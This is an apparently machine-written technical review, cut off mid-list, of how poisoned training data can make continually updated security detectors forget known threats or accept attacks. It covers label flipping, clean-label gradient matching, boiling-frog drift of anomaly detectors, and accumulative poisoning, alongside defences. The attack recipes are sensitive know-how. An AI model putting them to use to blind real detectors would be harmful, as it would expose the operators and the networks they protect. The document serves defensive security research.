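# Catastrophic forgetting as an attack surface: can poisoned training data make a detector lose known threats?

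## Continual learning, forgetting and where an attacker can intervene

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on new data. It affects any model that operators update in steps, including security detectors such as malware classifiers, spam filters, and intrusion detection systems, which sort network traffic into benign connections and types of attack. Researchers long treated forgetting as an engineering fault, but since about 2020 some have also studied it as a target, because an attacker who supplies part of the data for an update may be able to influence what the model forgets. Most of their experiments used small image datasets such as MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and only a few used network traffic or malware.

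Suppose a detector recognises two malware families, A and B, and a third, C, appears. The operator gathers labelled examples of C and goes on training with those alone. At each step the training procedure computes a gradient, i.e. the direction in which changes to the parameters would raise the error on C (the "loss") fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A and B play no part in the calculation. Write θ for the parameters, η for the step size, and g_A and g_C for the gradients of the loss on each family. After one step, to a first approximation,

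L_A(θ − η g_C) ≈ L_A(θ) − η ⟨g_A, g_C⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. When it is positive, the gradients point broadly the same way, and learning C also improves detection of A. When it is negative, the gradients conflict, and each step towards C makes detection of A worse. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a training method that stores some examples from each earlier dataset, checks the sign of this inner product at every step and corrects any step where it is negative. An attacker who wants the detector to lose A can use the same quantity to search for training examples whose gradients conflict with A's as strongly as possible.

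Continual learning, also called incremental learning, means training one model on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, without fully retraining it on all the earlier ones. The setting is class-incremental when new classes arrive over time and the model must tell all the classes apart, as with A, B and C.

### Early evidence, and why operators still update in steps

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Hinton and colleagues expected new learning to disturb old learning somewhat, but supposed that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with a network that learned 17 sums involving the number one and then 17 involving two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero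 by the fifteenth, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). Ratcliff found the same effect in other networks in 1990.

French attributed catastrophic forgetting to a network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. The same network can learn both the old and the new data if training interleaves them, so lack of capacity is not the explanation.

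An obvious remedy is to retrain on all the data, old and new. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry tend to do this from time to time, despite the expense. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, call it infeasible for a security operations centre because the archive grows without limit, labels cost money, and new attacks go undetected during each retraining. They cite 48,185 newly catalogued software vulnerabilities in 2025. "Infeasible" is probably too strong as a general claim, since their own comparison includes a model trained on all 683,167 training records and they ran everything on a single graphics card. A live network does produce far more traffic than a benchmark, though. An operator who retrains from a clean archive avoids most attacks on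 forgetting, but any poisoned samples that enter the archive stay there.

### Three families of remedies

Regularisation-based methods penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. In the general form that Liu and Ditzler (2023) give in *PACOL*, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i at the end of the previous task, Iᵢ is an estimate of that parameter's importance for earlier tasks, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. When λ is very large, the important parameters hardly move, so the model keeps A and B but learns little about C. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability means retaining old knowledge and plasticity means being able to acquire new knowledge.

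The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It penalizes moving parameters away from their old values, more strongly for parameters that matter more. It estimates importance from the Fisher information, which near a good solution measures how sharply the loss curves as each parameter changes. The researchers tested EWC on several versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first version after moving to the second. Penalizing all parameters equally preserved more of the first version but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC preserved the first and learned the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication under the same title, again found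 much less forgetting than with plain training, though EWC was slightly worse at learning new tasks.

EWC is vulnerable because its penalty depends on how far parameters move and does not check the errors on A. If the importance estimates are wrong, or an attacker finds a damaging direction with low estimated importance, the penalty stays small while detection fails. Van de Ven and colleagues say that estimating importance correctly is very hard and that methods like EWC often struggle in class-incremental learning, where the model must separate classes it never saw together. On Ariffin and colleagues' intrusion detector, EWC finished with an accuracy of 0.03 even without an attacker.

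Replay is a more direct method that mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training. These examples come from a replay buffer, where they are stored, or from a second model that generates imitations of the old data. Training then minimises the loss on current and replayed examples together. A small amount of replay can be enough, because retaining something is usually easier than learning it for the first time. Replayed examples can still account for a large share of the objective. In deep generative replay, as Liu and Ditzler describe it, the current data receive a weight of 1/τ at task number τ, so by the fifth task generated examples receive four fifths of the weight. An attacker who can corrupt the replayed examples can therefore influence most of the training signal.

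The remaining group of methods gives tasks separate parameters. Training a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, provided the system knows which network to use. A detector is not told which update introduced a suspicious file's malware family, so it has to infer this or combine the networks' outputs. One compromise, among the methods Kluss and Bunzel (2026) attack in *Catastrophic Learning*, freezes the old feature-extracting layers and adds a new set at every update. The model then grows with each task, and Ariffin and colleagues consider such designs difficult to use where a detector has to respond within a strict time limit.

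### Measuring what an update costs

The usual summary of forgetting is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define from a table of test accuracies. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i. For T tasks,

BWT = 1/(T−1) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T−1

Suppose the detector correctly classifies 95% of A's test samples just after learning A, and 90% of B's just after learning B. After the update on C, these figures fall to 55% and 80%. Backward transfer is the mean of the two changes, −0.40 and −0.10, which is −0.25. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured backward transfer on a sequence of 20 rotated versions of MNIST. An ordinary network scored −0.08 with one pass over each task's data and −0.40 with five passes, while EWC scored −0.19 with one pass and −0.11 with five.

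An average is poor at revealing a targeted attack. If a detector has learned ten earlier families and an attacker cuts accuracy on one of them by 90 points without affecting the rest, backward transfer is −0.09, about what the ordinary network above showed after a single pass with no attacker. Improvements can also offset losses. *FreeMOCA* (2026), which applies continual learning to malicious code, defines forgetting as the negative part of the average, so a gain on one family can hide a loss on another. Ariffin and colleagues avoid this by measuring each task's fall from its best earlier accuracy and setting negative falls to zero before averaging. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out another problem with backward transfer, which is that a method that barely learns new tasks can score well because it has little accuracy to lose. For a detector, it is more informative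 to report recall for each family, i.e. the fraction of that family's real samples that it flags, alongside the false alarm rate.

### What an attacker may control

Incoming inputs are the easiest thing for an attacker to influence, because defenders collect malware and hostile traffic for the next update, and attackers produce both. Some of this material is easy to shape. Ariffin and colleagues observe that an attacker can set the timing of network packets by pacing their transmission. Liu and Ditzler cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that poisoning public, web-scale datasets could cost under 60 dollars. Such attackers normally can't control labels, so researchers study clean-label poisoning, which alters inputs but leaves their labels correct. In *PACOL*, the attacker may make only small, bounded changes to examples of the current task.

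To control labels, an attacker needs closer access to the operator, e.g. through an insider or a compromised labelling pipeline. The attacker can then carry out label flipping, which means attaching wrong labels to examples. The version that Liu and Ditzler test requires even more, because the attacker inserts examples of an old task into a later one under false labels. In the malware case, the attacker would have to possess samples of A, get them into the batch for C, and have the operator accept the wrong label for each.

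Sometimes one party supplies or handles an entire update. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that an attacker could gain broad access through a malicious employee, an intrusion on the database server or an outsourced training company. They distinguish full control of a dataset from control over some of its data points. Their attacks target plasticity as well as stability. An attacker who knows what the operator will add next can poison an earlier update so that the detector doesn't learn the new threat properly.

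How often the attacker can return also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an adversary by the number of tasks poisoned, the budget for each attack and the pattern of the poison. It treats attacks as infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays finite however long learning continues. *Amnesia* (2026) stresses in its survey of the field that some backdoor attacks need only one compromised task, while others need all of them. Attacks that need only one seem much more plausible, because the attacker doesn't have to keep access through every data refresh.

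The replay buffer sits inside the operator's systems, so it is harder for an attacker to reach than incoming data. It also persists between updates, so corrupting it once can affect every later update. Ariffin and colleagues assume an attacker who can overwrite stored examples but cannot touch the model, and suggest that the attacker could gain this access by breaching the example store or the labelling pipeline behind it. *Amnesia* identifies a separate point of attack in the sampler, which picks the stored examples to rehearse. Tampering with the sampler leaves the examples and their labels intact, so an audit of the buffer's contents would not detect it.

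An attacker who knows the model can work more precisely. Of the six attacks by Kluss and Bunzel, two swap labels or images and need no access to the model, while the other four compute gradients and need either the model or an approximation of it. An attacker can try to build an approximation by querying the deployed system, in the hope that samples crafted against the copy also work on the original. The *Theory* paper assumes a strong adversary who knows the current model state and the dataset. That assumption is sensible for finding limits on a defence, but estimating the risk to a particular product requires working out who could have that knowledge.

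### Four ways to lose a detection

Suppose recall on family A drops from 95% to 10% after an update. Several faults can cause this drop, and they need different repairs.

The easiest cause to rule out is a moved decision threshold. Many detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. If the update has shifted the scores or the threshold, samples of A may still score higher than benign files but fall below the threshold. In that case, the curve of recall against false-alarm rate across all possible thresholds looks the same as before the update, and resetting the threshold restores detection.

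In other cases, the model still separates A from everything else but gives it the wrong label. A confusion matrix, the table of true classes against predicted ones, shows A's samples concentrated in another class's column. If the model labels A as C, the alarm still sounds, perhaps with the wrong response attached, but if it labels A as benign, the detector misses the attack. A detector with low accuracy can also still raise alarms. When Ariffin and colleagues trained their detector on successive attacks without protection, it ended up assigning nearly all traffic to the newest attack classes, so it would have flagged almost everything, including benign connections.

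The deeper fault is that the network no longer computes the features that distinguished A. To test for it, an investigator freezes every layer except the last, replaces the last with a new linear layer (a linear probe), trains the probe on labelled examples of the old task, and measures its accuracy. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls the drop in the model's own accuracy shallow forgetting and the drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. If shallow forgetting is large and deep forgetting is small, the network still has the information, but its output layer no longer uses it correctly.

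Results differ on how often forgetting is only shallow. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a network whose accuracy on its first task fell from 0.548 to zero, then recovered to 0.415 when the experimenters replaced only the output layer. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) likewise found that networks trained without any protection against forgetting often lost little by this measure. In contrast, *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduced an experiment by Hess and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that probe accuracy for the fifth task quickly fell to its level from before the network had trained on that task.

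The findings seem to disagree partly because the studies use different baselines. A probe can score fairly well using generic features that the network did not learn from the task being tested. In the *Accessibility Collapse* experiment, probes on the outputs of the two earliest layers reached 0.669 and 0.662, higher than the intact network had ever scored, so it is doubtful that they recovered only specific knowledge of the first task. Hess and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy before the network learned the task. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports a result between the two positions. Realigning the old and new features with a linear map restored most of the old performance, but some was still missing for every training method except one.

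For an operator, the difference determines how much repair is needed. If A's features survive, it may be enough to train a new output layer on some clean samples of A. The probe also needs such samples, so an operator who has discarded the old data cannot run it, and one whose only copy is in a poisoned buffer cannot trust its result.

A backdoor is a learned response to a mark chosen by the attacker. Here it makes the model pass samples of A that carry the mark and flag all the others. Recall on a clean test set barely changes, so the 10% above would appear only among marked samples. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of marked threats that the detector treats as benign, alongside accuracy on clean data. They can compute this rate because they planted the mark, but a defender who does not know the mark has no marked test set to compute it on.

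### One per cent of what?

Papers on poisoning often report small percentages, which can't be interpreted without a denominator. If a continual learner is trained on five tasks of 10,000 examples each, an attacker who poisons 1,000 examples of the third task has poisoned 10% of that task's data and 2% of all the data. The 10% figure describes the attack better, because the learner never trains on all five tasks at once, and one in ten new examples is poisoned during the third update.

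The gap can be much wider with replay buffers. Ariffin and colleagues report an attack at "a 1% budget", where 1% is the share of each class's training records that the buffer keeps. The attacker then flips the label of every record in the buffer, so 100% of the buffer is poisoned. Training combines the buffer with the new data, and the poisoned share of this combined set can be calculated from the class sizes they publish. It is roughly 4% in the first update after the attack begins, when the new classes are large, and about 45% in the next. The last update adds only 3,545 new records to some 6,800 flipped ones, which raises the poisoned share to about two thirds.

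The *Theory* paper caps the expected squared size of the changes to a task's data rather than the share of examples altered, so the attacker can alter a few examples heavily or all of them slightly. *PACOL* defines its budget with two numbers, the fraction of the current task that the attacker alters and the largest permitted change to any one input. A result at a 1% budget in one of these papers cannot be compared with a result at 1% in another unless both percentages refer to the same quantity.

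## Slow poisoning of detectors that update on incoming data

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity differs too much from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new kinds. But normal activity changes, so operators keep updating the detector on recent data, usually leaving out whatever raised an alarm.

An attacker can exploit these updates by sending inputs that are slightly odd but still acceptable. The next update treats them as normal and shifts the detector's limit slightly toward them. The attacker then sends inputs that would have raised an alarm before the update but now pass. After enough rounds, the detector accepts the real attack. Nobody has to mislabel data or break into the operator's systems. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls its version the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale that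 a frog will let itself be boiled if the water heats slowly. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) uses the same image for a separate attack on network coordinate systems, which estimate the delays between computers.

### Dragging a centre

The simplest detector of this kind treats every input as a point. It stores the mean c of its n training points (the centroid) and accepts any new point within a distance r of c. It adds each accepted point to the training data and recalculates c. In 2006 Nelson and Joseph worked out how fast an attacker can move c when the detector never discards data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved the result again and extended it to detectors that do discard data.

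Kloft and Laskov assume a strong attacker who always knows the algorithm, the training data and the current position of the centre. The attacker can add points but cannot change or delete existing ones. In the first part of the analysis, every new point comes from the attacker, and the detector updates after each one. They class this as a causative integrity attack, using the taxonomy from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues. In this type of attack, the attacker acts during training and wants attacks to go unnoticed.

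Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that lies outside the radius. The best move is to place a new point on the line from c towards A, at exactly distance r from c, because any point further out would raise an alarm. If the detector keeps all its data, the first such point moves the mean by r/(n+1), the second by r/(n+2), and so on. Measured in radii, the total shift after i points is

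D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To achieve a shift D the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D.

Now suppose that the detector keeps only n points, and each new point pushes an old one out. In the easiest version to analyse, the update removes a point's worth of weight at the current mean. Every attack point then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, and the total shift is simply

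D = i/n

For a detector with 1,000 initial points, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

| Shift of the centre | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Discarding old data helps the attacker because it keeps the weight of each new point at 1/n, when that weight would otherwise shrink as the archive grows, and because it removes the clean points that held the centre in place. By the end of the three-radius attack on the detector that keeps everything, a new point has a weight of about 1/20,000, so it barely moves the centre. But Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector that keeps all its data hardly adjusts to new conditions, which was the reason for updating it.

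The attack's speed depends somewhat on which point the detector discards. Removing a random point gives the same i/n displacement on average. Kloft and Laskov treat removing the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but their update rule implies that it is worse for the defender when the attacker supplies all the new data. The first points removed are clean ones scattered around the original centre, which lies well behind the current one, so each swap moves the mean by more than r/n. Under this rule, with n = 1,000, the first 1,000 attack points move the centre by about 1.7 radii, and roughly 1,700 move it by three.

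Another option is to remove the point most similar to the new one, which ought to preserve the variety of the old data. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 initial points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The shift still grew linearly, and it grew faster in higher dimensions, where this rule was even less secure than removing the average.

Another test of the attack used real web traffic, with 2,950 harmless requests recorded at a research institute and exploits from 20 classes. The detector started with 250 points and, whenever it added a new one, discarded that point's nearest neighbour. The attacks progressed about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts, probably because the attacker had to approximate the ideal points with byte strings that could occur in a real request. Even so, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the initial number of points.

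In these data, an attacker would have needed far less than three radii. With a training set of 1,000 requests, the typical distance from an exploit to the edge of the accepted region ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii, depending on the class. At such short distances the logarithmic and linear formulas give almost the same result, as the first row of the table shows. Keeping all the data therefore does little against an attack that already looks fairly similar to normal traffic, though it protects strongly against one that looks very different.

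### When most of the traffic is genuine

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming training points, with the rest coming from genuine users. Each attack point pushes the centre outwards by r/n. Genuine points are on average still at the original centre, so each pulls it back by D × r/n. The pull grows as the centre moves away, and the two forces balance when

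ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν)

The attacker's share of the traffic limits the expected shift, however long the attack continues. With 5% of the traffic, the limit is about 0.05 radii, and a shift of three radii would require 75%. For the 20 classes of exploit, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They checked the highest figure in a simulation, where the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

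This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential effort required in the previous case, because patience no longer helps the attacker. (Researchers have since looked for similar limits on the repeated poisoning of continual learners.) But the guarantee depends on a large, continuing flow of genuine traffic. Kloft and Laskov think that controlling 5% to 20% of the traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site, but it might cost very little on a quiet internal server.

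The proof also assumes that the average of normal traffic stays constant, but operators update their detectors because that average changes. If normal traffic drifts towards the attack, it pulls the detector's centre back towards its original position less strongly.

There is a further complication, which Kloft and Laskov do address. As the centre moves, some genuine points fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back. Their remedy is to watch the false alarm rate and, if it exceeds a limit α, to restore a safe earlier state and switch off updates for a time. The limit on the shift then becomes

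D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 15% of the traffic under the attacker's control and a false alarm limit of 0.5%, this raises the maximum shift only from 0.176 to 0.182 radii. The same rule would stop the three-radius attack long before it finished. Once the centre has moved by more than two radii, every point inside the original boundary is outside the new one, so the detector flags all of them.

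To apply the rule, an operator has to measure the false alarm rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov used held-out traffic known to be harmless. For a live system, they suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, and applying it only once there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence. An attacker's own traffic could distort an estimate based on the cache alone, so a separate trusted sample seems necessary.

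### A few weeks of extra network traffic

Rubinstein and colleagues studied a more complicated detector of traffic floods across a backbone network. Traffic volumes on the network's links tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector identifies these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It then splits each new measurement into a part that the patterns explain and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

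The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack that will flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. During the training period, the attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, to the same route. PCA learns the patterns that account for the most variance in the traffic, so the chaff shifts those patterns towards that route. When the flood comes, the detector attributes most of it to ordinary variation, and the remainder stays below the threshold.

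*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first experiments, which used data from Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 main nodes. The data contained a measurement of each link for every five minutes. The detector trained on one week and monitored the next. Without poisoning, it missed 4% of the attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the chosen route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The figures for added traffic are percentages of traffic volume, so they can't be compared with ν above, which is a share of training points.

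The attacker achieved these results by watching traffic volume at the entry point and adding more chaff when it was high. Adding chaff at random times worked less well. Either way, the attacker needed to control only one entry point, for example through a compromised router, and could not delay or remove anyone else's traffic.

A Boiling Frog attack spreads the poisoning over several weeks. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic after removing whatever it flagged. A small first dose slightly shifts the patterns the detector learns, so the following week's training data can include a larger dose. When volume rose by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared schedules in which the chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. The two faster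 schedules greatly increased the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower two took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

Using more principal components did not help the defender. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore replaced the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate, with the median absolute deviation, a more robust measure of spread. It is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Their detector, Antidote, looks for directions in which this measure is largest. It also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more large remainders than the bell curve assumed in the original method.

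With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector did little better than random guessing, while Antidote was only slightly affected. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well in Nelson's comparison. He also found that the original detector had weak spots before anyone attacked it, because on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles the patterns it treated as normal already covered much of any extra traffic. Antidote did not have this problem there, though both detectors were moderately vulnerable on one route at Washington.

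Robust statistics thus gave good protection here with little downside. But the result covers only one network and one kind of attack, and it is weak evidence about detectors built on neural networks, which have no single measure of spread that a defender could replace.

### Retraining only on data that raised no alert

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied gradual poisoning of neural detectors in industrial control systems, where sensors report to a controller that operates pumps and valves. Their title suggests that such detectors resist it. But in the later version of the work, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), most of the attacks worked, although some required so much poisoned data that they would be hard to carry out in a real plant.

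The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and then reconstructs it. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alert when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for a short period.

The attacker has taken over one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The controller and the detector both receive the false readings. In one attack, the sensor reports a low water level while the tank is full, so the controller keeps the inflow open until the tank overflows. An unpoisoned detector would flag the sudden change in the reported level.

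Only readings that raise no alert enter the next round of training. This looks like a safeguard, and it does rule out large jumps. But a gradual attack consists entirely of readings that raise no alert, so the filter lets all of them through. Kravchik and colleagues wrote the requirement into the attacker's optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a set of poisoned readings such that, after retraining,

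- the planned attack raises no alert,
- the poisoned readings themselves raise no alert, and
- normal readings still raise no alert.

The last condition makes this attack harder to notice than one that shifts a centroid with a fixed radius. An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct the new readings while still reconstructing the old ones, so the attack need not cause a rise in false alarms that would reveal it.

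Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of finding the poisoned readings. The simpler one moves step by step from a normal signal towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever the detector raises an alert. The other works backwards through the training process to estimate how changing each poisoned reading would affect the final error on the planned attack.

They tested both methods on data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. They chose seven recorded attacks that falsified a tank's water level and tried each against detectors that examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 and 30 readings. The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of these 28 cases and the more elaborate one in 20. Successful attacks needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a whole stretch of false readings. On artificial signals, large changes often took several times as much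 poisoned data as the original training set contained. Supplying that much data takes time, during which someone may notice the attack or ordinary changes in the plant may undo it.

Some simple changes made the attacks harder. Lowering the alert threshold meant that the attacker needed more samples, and it made some attacks fail. On the plant data, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms. Using longer sequences also helped, but slightly reduced detection performance. A third defence ran two detectors in parallel, one with short sequences and one with long ones, so that the attacker had to deceive both. For the larger of two changes to an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 samples against the short-sequence detector and 5 against the long-sequence detector, but 62 against the pair.

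The pair was tested only on artificial signals, so it has not been shown to protect a plant. The attacks were not run on a working plant either. The recordings did not contain the true water levels during the attacks, so Kravchik and colleagues imitated each attack by altering recordings of normal operation. Calculating the poison also took too long for real-time use. In a follow-up, *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, the researchers considered a plant that actively counters the attack, and asked whether poison made for one detector also works on another.

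### A moved boundary and a forgotten class

None of the detectors described so far had learned the attack it ended up missing. Each had a model of normal activity, and the poisoning shifted that model until it included the attack. A malware classifier that forgets family A, by contrast, loses something it had learned.

A centroid that has moved a long way rejects traffic it used to accept, so the operator sees more false alarms. A classifier that has learned to treat A as benign stops raising alarms about A, and the operator won't notice the loss without testing it on samples of A. An operator can therefore check an anomaly detector for drift by testing it on a trusted set of old, normal data, or by running a frozen copy alongside it and looking at inputs on which the two disagree. For a classifier, the test set has to include each of the earlier threats.

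Repair also requires different data in the two cases. Rebuilding a description of normal activity requires clean normal data, which are usually plentiful, while teaching a classifier to recognise A again requires samples of A. Restoring a saved version works in both cases, but it also discards every legitimate change made since that version was saved.

The distinction is less clear for a detector with many parameters. An autoencoder uses the same parameters for all inputs, so training it to accept one kind of false reading could change its response to others. Kravchik and colleagues measured whether the planned attack went undetected and whether the detector still accepted normal data. A drop in the detection of unrelated attacks would be closer to forgetting, and an operator would have to test for it separately.

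### Quiet preparation and sudden collapse

Gradual poisoning can also prepare a model for sudden damage. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) considers models that keep training on a live stream. The attack begins after the model has trained on the stream for some time. In the accumulative phase, the attacker makes small changes to incoming data, chosen to suit the model's current state. Performance barely changes, but the model becomes increasingly sensitive to one particular batch of data, the trigger batch. When that batch arrives, a single update ruins the model.

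The first-order approximation from the previous section helps to explain how this is possible. Write g_V for the gradient of the loss on ordinary data and g_P for the gradient on the trigger batch. One training step on the trigger batch changes the loss on ordinary data by about

−η ⟨g_V, g_P⟩

If the model has not been prepared, the attacker can influence only g_P, through the choice of batch. The accumulative phase also lets the attacker influence the model's parameters, which affect both gradients. The attacker optimises the preparation and the trigger batch together to make the two gradients conflict as strongly as possible.

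Pang and colleagues tested the attack against several anomaly detection methods and against gradient clipping, which limits the size of any single update. The prepared attack evaded these defences better than poisoning without preparation did. This is plausible because the defences act on one batch or one step at a time, while the preparation spreads the harm over many.

This attack is demanding because the attacker must be able to alter the data stream and track the model's state during training. It also requires updates to take effect immediately, before anyone can intervene. A malware classifier that is updated weekly is a less suitable target, because its operator can test each new version before release and would see the collapse. But a model could pass the same test while the attacker is still preparing, because the collapse comes only after the trigger batch arrives. *Exploring Model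 Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) addresses this problem by looking for signs of the attack in how the model changes during training.

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) describes an attack meant to cause forgetting in models that use test-time training. In this technique, a deployed model keeps adjusting its parameters to the inputs it receives so that it can handle data unlike its training data. Because these inputs have no labels, the model trains on an auxiliary task for which it can generate the right answers itself. These adjustments usually improve its performance on the main task as well.

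Updates on an auxiliary task help the main task only as long as both tasks change the shared parameters in compatible ways. A carefully chosen input can cause an update that suits the auxiliary task but damages the main one. Perry found that a short sequence of crafted inputs could reduce the model's accuracy to that of a coin flip.

Unlike the anomaly detectors above, the model here loses an ability it acquired in training. The attacker also needs less access than in most poisoning attacks, because anyone who can submit inputs to the model is in effect supplying training data. Crafting the inputs still takes some knowledge of how the model will respond. The damage accumulates because each adjustment carries over to the next input. Resetting the model to its original parameters after every input would prevent this buildup, but it would also erase whatever the model had learned from earlier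 inputs.

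## Mislabelled examples of an old class: the PACOL experiments

A direct way to make a classifier forget a class is to train it on mislabelled examples of that class in a later update. Liu and Ditzler tested this attack in *PACOL*, along with a less conspicuous one that leaves every label correct but is designed to change the model's parameters in the same way. All their experiments used small images.

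*Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) introduced the less conspicuous attack a year earlier and tested it on three regularisation-based methods. The two papers have the same authors, although the text of *PACOL* gives Huayu Li's surname as "Liu".

### Wrong labels in a later update

In the label-flipping attack, the attacker adds samples of family A to the update on family C with wrong labels. If there are only two labels, the attacker swaps them. If there are more, the attacker replaces each correct label with a random wrong one.

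Ideally, the attacker would choose the poison P by solving

maximise over P: L_A(θ*), where θ* minimises the loss on the later tasks and P together

L_A is the loss on the old task and θ* is the parameters after training. Solving this is hard because one optimisation is nested inside another, so evaluating any candidate P requires training the model on it. Label flipping avoids the search, since a model that fits wrong labels for A must get A wrong.

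Flipped examples also have a strong effect for their number. Take a classifier with two possible answers that assigns probability p to the correct label of some sample. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the given label, the gradients for the flipped and the correct label are related by

g_flipped = −(p / (1 − p)) × g_correct

The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the flipped-label gradient grows with the model's confidence in the correct label. At p = 0.99, it is 99 times as large as the correct-label gradient. Flipping the label therefore produces the largest gradient on samples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence.

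Liu and Ditzler argue that label flipping does more damage in continual learning than in training on a fixed dataset. They give no fixed-dataset results for comparison, but the argument makes sense. In a fixed dataset, correctly labelled examples of A usually outnumber the flipped ones and counteract them. In a later update without replay, the flipped examples may be the only examples of A.

### Imitating the gradient with correct labels

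Training data affect a model only through the gradients they produce. If an altered sample of C, still labelled C, produced the same gradient as a mislabelled sample of A, one training step on either would change the parameters identically. The clean-label attack searches for such alterations:

minimise over x′: dist( ∇θ L(f(x′; θ), y_C), ∇θ L(f(x_A; θ), y′_A) )

subject to |x′ − x_C| ≤ ε at every pixel

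Here f(x; θ) is the output of a model with parameters θ for the input x, L is the cross-entropy loss, and ∇θ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. The attacker starts with genuine images x_C from the current task and their correct labels y_C, and alters the images to get x′. The attacker uses the old images x_A and their wrong labels y′_A only to calculate the gradient to imitate, and never adds them to the training data. The limit ε, which keeps the alterations small, was 10% of the brightness range in the experiments on regularisation-based methods and about 6% in those on generative replay.

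The function dist measures how far apart the two gradients are. On the handwritten digits, Liu and Ditzler used the squared Euclidean distance, which is small only if the gradients agree in both direction and length. On the harder image sets they used negative cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them.

Gradients change as the model trains, so images crafted for one state of the model may stop working a few steps later. *PACOL* therefore alternates between altering the images and training a copy of the model on them, so that the poison works at several stages of training.

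The argument that the two attacks are equivalent applies only to a single training step without a penalty or replay, but the learners under attack use one or the other. An exact match may also be impossible within the limit ε. These conditions make equal damage unlikely, and the clean-label attack did much less damage.

### What the attacker must know

Liu and Ditzler describe three versions of the clean-label attack. In all three, the attacker can alter part of the incoming data and has some data from the old task.

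- **White-box:** the attacker has the model's parameters just before the poisoned task, the data for that task, and the old task's training data.
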